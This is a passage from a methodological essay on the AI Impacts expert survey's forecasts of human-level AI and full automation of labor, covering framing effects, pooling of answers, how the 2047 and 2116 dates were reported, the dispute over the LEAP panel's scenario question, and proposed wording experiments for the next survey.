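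Forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier between those waves, and the shift was statistically significant for both among people who were given fixed probabilities. Forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys also moved earlier, by an average of one year. Grace and colleagues found earlier dates for 21 of these tasks and later dates for the other 11.

For people who were given fixed years, the published evidence is indirect. In 2023, their 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years away, and a combined date must lie between the dates for the two framings. Fixed years gave the later date in 2022, as they did in 2023, so the fixed-years date in 2022 must have been more than 37 years away. The wait in this framing therefore fell by more than three years.

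A three-year fall is within the sampling error of the 2022 forecast, but the true fall was probably much larger. In 2023, the forecast wait was 1.4 times as long in the fixed-years framing as in the combined forecast. If the same ratio held in 2022, the fixed-years wait was about 52 years then and had fallen by about 18 years by 2023. This is a guess, but anyone can calculate the actual figure from the released data.

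In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America. Grace and colleagues also found that in 2016 the Asian group gave earlier dates for all four single occupations, although the difference for truck drivers was less than half a year.

The 2019 survey found the same pattern after adjusting for framing. The coefficient for an undergraduate degree in Asia was −0.495, and e^(−0.495) is 0.61, so these respondents' waits were about 39% shorter than those of similar respondents from North America. (Like the other results in that table, this one doesn't survive the correction for multiple tests.)

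The software assigns framings at random within every region, so the framing can create a regional difference only if people from different regions react to it differently. The persistence of the pattern is evidence that answers reflect something about the respondents as well as the question. This could be a general optimism about technology, so the pattern could appear even if no one had a precise forecast.

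### Extrapolating from progress so far

ESPAI also has a way of estimating a date that doesn't ask for future years or probabilities. Respondents name the area of AI they have worked in longest and how long they have worked in it. They then estimate what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extend that rate of progress in a straight line:

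total years = years in the area / fraction of the distance covered

Someone who has seen a quarter of the distance covered in 5 years would project 5 / 0.25 = 20 years. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL forecast.

The formula counts years from when the person entered the area, so in the example, 5 of the 20 years have already passed and 15 remain. The paper presents 19 years as the time until human-level performance but doesn't mention subtracting the years already worked. Anyone reusing the figure should check in the data whether those years were subtracted, because the median respondent had worked in their area for 5 years.

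The projection also assumes a constant rate of progress, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first. Grace and colleagues therefore think 19 years is an overestimate for those areas. Small differences in judgment can also change the total by years. If the person in the example had estimated the fraction covered at 20%, the total would have been 25 years, and at 30% it would have been about 17.

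How these projections relate to HLMI is uncertain. Some areas are defined by a goal, such as speech recognition, and others by a method, such as reinforcement learning. Machines might master every task using only a few of these methods, so HLMI does not require any particular share of areas to reach human level first. Also, 19 years is the median of many people's projections, which is not the same as a date with a 50% probability.

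Even so, the result is useful because the framing effect can't have produced it. It suggests that an HLMI date a few decades away roughly matches how researchers see progress in their own work. It helps less in choosing between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because it may depend on whatever narrow sense of "task" people apply to HLMI.

### Whether averaging helps

In the paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues gave several reasons to take the combined forecasts seriously. Progress in fields such as computing hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, so experts may be able to extrapolate it. The average of many people's predictions also tends to be more accurate than the prediction of a random person. But they also cited a long-term study in which political experts predicted outcomes less well than crude statistical extrapolation did.

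A commenter in the online discussion *Does the AI survey paper say experts are biased in any direction?* says Katja Grace thinks expert opinion on timelines should be weighted down "a lot", and objects that the survey paper's discussion section argues the opposite.

The later paper is more cautious. Grace and colleagues write that in other contexts, averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate, but that large framing effects suggest even the combined answer to a particular question isn't an accurate guide. They conclude that researchers' forecasts should be combined with other evidence, such as trends in AI performance and economic models.

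The disagreement turns on what kind of error the answers contain. If μ is the probability that an unbiased group would give, b is the bias that a question produces in everyone, and eᵢ is respondent i's own error, then the average answer from n people is

average = μ + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The individual errors tend to cancel as n grows, but b stays the same. In 2023, 837 people forecast HLMI under the fixed-years framing, so the standard error was at most 1.7 percentage points. A survey a hundred times as large would reduce that maximum to 0.17 points, but the gap of at least 15 points between the framings would remain.

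Pooling the two framings doesn't necessarily remove the bias. If their biases are b₁ and b₂, and the groups are equal in size, the pooled forecast has a bias of (b₁ + b₂)/2, which is zero only if the biases are equal and opposite. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate b₁ − b₂, but estimating b₁ + b₂ requires knowing the right answer, which no survey of forecasts can provide. Both framings could produce forecasts that are too late, as they did in 2016 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest.

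## Reporting the results and wording the next survey

Articles that give the 2023 survey's date for HLMI or FAOL usually give only the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Of the other 13, 11 cited no numbers, one cited only the risk of extinction, and one cited forecasts for two narrow tasks.

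Seven articles are a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If each of the six articles with a single result had been equally likely to report HLMI or FAOL, the chance of all six reporting HLMI would have been 1 in 64.

Putting HLMI first makes sense because it has more than twice as many answers as FAOL and its 50% date needs less extrapolation. But that doesn't justify leaving out the FAOL date, which comes from the same survey and is 69 years later. The choice matters for one of the six, an economics paper about AI and interest rates, because a 30-year bond sold in 2023 matures six years after the HLMI date and 63 years before the FAOL date.

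Journalists also favoured single numbers. VentureBeat headlined its story on the HLMI result *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 were all about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

Grace and colleagues put both dates, 2047 and 2116, in the abstract of the journal version in October 2025. The payments news site PYMNTS covered it under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The article mentions 2116 only further down, as a sign of "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation." This treats the later date as a forecast of adoption, a reading the questionnaire told respondents to avoid. Both dates are about feasibility, and nobody knows why they differ. The headline also leaves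 out the probability, and "could arrive by 2047" would be true whether the chance was 5% or 50%.

AI Impacts did better in its own summary of the 2023 results. It wrote that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades, a range that covers both the 13-year fall for HLMI and the 48-year fall for FAOL. It added that the two questions "got very different answers".

### Ways to report the dates

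An author who wants to summarise the 2023 forecasts has at least four options:

| Way of reporting | 2023 result |
|---|---|
| Both dates | 50% by 2047 for all tasks, 50% by 2116 for all occupations |
| Combined estimate | 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073, 80% by 2103 |
| Range with the spread of opinion | Most likely between 2048 and 2103; the middle half of researchers gave 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103 |
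| Separate framings, tasks only | 50% by 2040 (fixed probabilities) or 2057 (fixed years) |

Reporting both dates most closely matches what AI Impacts asked. Adamczewski objects that one headline number will spread anyway, and that offering two makes it easier for readers to pick the one that fits their preconceptions. The citation check supports the first point, but it doesn't show why the authors chose HLMI.

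His alternative is the combined estimate. He resampled the FAOL answers so that each question had equal weight, pooled the individual curves for tasks and occupations, and took the median curve. He is moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement.

Weighting the HLMI and FAOL questions equally is a choice that affects the combined forecast. In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave an average chance of 34.7% for HLMI within 20 years and 12.3% for FAOL. Equal weights give a combined 23.5%, while counting every respondent once would give about 28%, because more people forecast HLMI. With the second method, the combined forecast would change if AI Impacts split respondents differently between the two questions in a later wave, even if nobody had changed their mind.

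Using the median instead of the mean matters more. In 2048 the published curves are at about 51% for HLMI and 18% for FAOL, which average about 35%, but the median of the pooled curves is only 20%. The figure "20% by 2048" therefore reflects the use of the median as well as the pooling.

The 50% date of 2073 also doesn't describe either group well. Among people who answered in years, at least 85% of the HLMI group put their own 50% date in 2073 or earlier. At least half of the FAOL group put theirs in 2093 or later.

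Whether to pool the answers depends on whether the two questions are about the same event. The survey's designers meant them to be, and if respondents read them that way, the gap is measurement error and averaging is reasonable. Adamczewski adds that earlier analysts already pool answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. He argues that anyone who objects to pooling in principle should want those results reported separately too.

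A good objection to this argument is that tasks and occupations may be different things to the people answering. Both framings ask when HLMI will arrive, so pooling them combines two measurements of one thing. Pooling answers about tasks and occupations may be more like asking half of a group when a new bridge will open to cars and the other half when it will open to trains, then combining their answers into a date that forecasts neither. This is a real possibility for ESPAI, since some of the evidence suggests that researchers read "task" narrowly.

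The combined estimate of 2073 therefore suits someone who needs a single input for a model and is willing to assume that the questions are equivalent. For most other purposes, reporting the two dates separately is safer, because readers can combine them later but can't work them out from the combined estimate.

Adamczewski recommends against reporting only the year with a 50% chance, since a single year hides how uncertain the forecast is. He would report two points on the curve and, where there is room, the spread of individual answers. He is most confident about reporting the spread, which doesn't depend on pooling, so an author could also report it for HLMI and FAOL separately.

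He admits that he is simplifying when he writes about what "the median expert thinks" about 2048 and 2103, since no respondent answered a question about either year. He also points out that rounding them to 2050 and 2100 loses nothing of value.

Separate results for each framing are the most informative but the hardest to fit into a sentence. They are also incomplete, because no one has published 50% dates for FAOL by framing. A technical report should still include them, and even a short summary can mention that the framing changed the HLMI date by 17 years.

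### An example summary

A fair paragraph on the 2023 results might read:

> In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those it invited. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues without major disruption. A separate, randomly chosen group forecast when machines could do every occupation, and its combined forecast reached 50% around 2116. The cause of this difference is unknown. The date for all tasks also depended on the form of the question. It was 2040 when researchers answered in years and 2057 when they answered in probabilities. Of those who named a year for a 50% chance on all tasks, the middle 70% put it between 7 and 50 years away. All of these dates are for when machines could do the work, not when employers would use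 them.

The paragraph includes the response rate because a reader can't judge the sample without it. It includes the condition about science because only the HLMI group saw that condition. It uses "around 2116" because the FAOL date has a margin of about seven years even before extrapolation.

A one-sentence summary can include both results: "AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but in every occupation only by 2116."

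### The dispute over the expert panel's scenarios

Researchers as well as journalists misreport survey questions. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of its own when it published its panel's first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, as did the institute in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the results.

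In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or a 90% chance of winning.

The blogger titotal took up the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and separated three questions:

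- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The panel answered the last of these questions. The report's main text presented the results as answers to the first, and a footnote described the second.

The answers can differ a lot even for someone who reasons perfectly. Adapting titotal's numbers, suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

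0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

She believes 23%, but because the institute scored forecasts by squared error, her best answer was 36%. If it had scored them by absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

The institute asked about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That would make a direct forecast hard to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that it is useful to separate a stubborn panelist's own view from their prediction of what peers will say. titotal replied that one question can't separate the two. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think that the panelists will answer at random.

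By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording. The text now gives the result as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake concerned one question out of 18. Karger maintained that it didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

Correcting the description couldn't fix the answers. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were predicting. At least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. The 23% is probably based on a mix of answers, some giving the probability of rapid progress and others a share of the panel, and no one can now tell which are which.

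Later accounts of the result differ too. Wladawsky-Berger used the corrected wording in December 2025, but AIgazine's undated article *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives "23% odds" of rapid progress.

The panel's 2026 results on AGI had a milder version of the problem. The question did ask for a probability, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported in a heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. Panelists were forecasting the panel's agreement, and the 2050 date assumes that the panel does agree. The heading omits both points, though the text below it includes them.

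Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario included a good deal of progress, and suspected that it pulled the answers upward. This complaint is closer to the ESPAI problem. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard cited the 69-year gap in ESPAI as evidence of how much wording can matter, and the author answered that it is reasonable to dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. Everyone on the panel saw the same three scenarios, so their answers can't show whether the scenarios influenced them. AI Impacts, by contrast, can measure its wording effects because it randomly assigned different versions of its questions.

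### Experiments on tasks and occupations

Comparing the existing versions shows gaps between the forecasts but not what causes them, because the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways at once. The next survey could vary each feature separately.

The most direct experiment is to ask the same people about both milestones, in random order. If the gap disappears once people have seen both definitions, they probably regard the two as nearly the same event. If it remains, the survey could ask them to name a job that machines still couldn't do even when machines could do every task. Each person's first answer would remain comparable with earlier waves, provided that they didn't expect the second question. The survey would be longer, though, and people may adjust their second answer just to look consistent.

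AI Impacts could test the assumption about science by adding one sentence to the FAOL question for half of the group that receives it. The sentence would tell them to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption, as the HLMI question already does. If expected disruption causes the gap, the average probability they give for FAOL within 20 years should rise from about 12% towards 35%. AI Impacts could instead delete the sentence from the HLMI question, but that would change the question behind the forecast that people cite most.

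To test the effect of examples, half of the FAOL group could forecast FAOL before the four jobs and the job they expect to be among the last automated. Half of the HLMI group could forecast those jobs before HLMI. If thinking about hard cases leads people to forecast later dates, these changes should make the FAOL forecasts earlier and the HLMI forecasts later. Swapping the order is better than removing the jobs because it keeps the job forecasts. But people who have just given a date for FAOL may fit their job forecasts to it, so only the half of the FAOL group that keeps the original order would continue the series of forecasts for single jobs.

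Three other explanations are that respondents assume tasks exclude physical work, that they think of tasks as narrow assignments, and that they take full automation to mean adoption. The next survey could give a random half of respondents a longer definition that rules out these readings, though many may not read it closely.

A question after the forecast would be a more reliable check of whether respondents used the survey's definition. The survey could describe a world in which machines can do every job better and more cheaply, but firms still employ people, and ask whether full automation of labor has arrived. Under the survey's definition it has, so anyone who answers "no" was probably forecasting adoption. A similar question for the HLMI group could describe machines that do every well-specified task but can't decide which research question to pursue. These checks take perhaps a minute,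 and because they come after the forecasts, the forecasts remain comparable with those from earlier surveys.

Cheaper than any of these experiments, AI Impacts could publish how many of its think-aloud test respondents read each question in each way.

### Experiments on years and probabilities

Offering "never" would show how much of the framing gap comes from people who doubt that HLMI will arrive at all. If doubt matters, a "never" box should make the fixed-probabilities forecasts later and bring them closer to the fixed-years ones. A box may also put the idea into people's heads, so a two-step question is better. Respondents would first give the chance c that the milestone ever arrives, and then their dates on the assumption that it does. If G(t) is the curve for those dates, the full forecast is

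F(t) = c × G(t)

If someone puts c at 70%, their 50% date is the year in which G reaches 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. Anyone who puts c below 50% has no 50% date. The panel's AGI question already has this two-step form, with 2100 as the limit. To adopt it, ESPAI would need to add a question and change its curve-fitting method, since the gamma curve always rises to 100%.

Asking about later years would help most with FAOL. Half of the fixed-years group could see 20, 50 and 100 years instead of 10, 20 and 50. The 50% date of 93 years would then fall inside the range they were asked about, so analysts would have to guess less. The change would also test whether people treat the list as "soon", "later" and "much later". If they do, their answers for 20 and 50 years should drop once those are the two nearest dates. But that half would no longer give a ten-year forecast, and some researchers may have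 nothing useful to say about the 2120s.

A further experiment would show respondents the curve that analysts fit to their answers, which they currently never see. The survey could also translate the curve into the other framing, for example "Your answers imply a 30% chance within 20 years and an even chance within 36," and then let respondents revise their answers.

If the two groups moved to a common date, that would suggest people can settle on one forecast once they see both forms of it. If only one group moved, its framing had probably led people to give answers that didn't match their beliefs. If neither moved, the first framing may have shaped the belief itself, or people may simply have clicked "accept". A badly fitting curve would mislead respondents, so the software should use one that passes through all three answers. The original answers would stay comparable if the survey saved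 them and showed the curves only after the last forecast.

### Paying for the experiments

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical so that it can report changes over time. A wording experiment can continue that series if a random group still gets the old questionnaire, but fewer people will answer each version.

The size of the FAOL sample is the main constraint. If the next survey gets 774 usable answers, as in 2023, AI Impacts could keep the old wording for 387 people and use the other 387 for experiments. The margin of error on the old FAOL series would then grow from about seven years to about ten.

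Running several experiments at once doesn't require dividing the second group into ever smaller pieces. The software can decide each change by a separate coin toss, so that one person gets the sentence about science and the old job order, another gets both changes, and so on. Every comparison then uses all 387 people, about 193 on each side. The standard error of the difference in average probability is at most

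50 × √(2/193) ≈ 5.1 percentage points

The experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 14 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error. The gap between HLMI and FAOL at 20 years is 22 points, so the experiment would reliably detect only a cause that accounts for well over half of the gap. It might miss several smaller causes that together account for all of it.

AI Impacts could improve on this at no cost by asking equal numbers of people about each milestone. With the 2023 sample, that would have produced about 1,244 answers for each. If half of the FAOL group saw the old wording, the margin of error on the FAOL date would be about eight years, and the experiments could detect effects of about 11 points, which is half of the gap. The margin on the HLMI date would still be only one to two years. Recruiting more people instead would cost $50 per respondent, and the team has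 already written to every address it could find at six venues.
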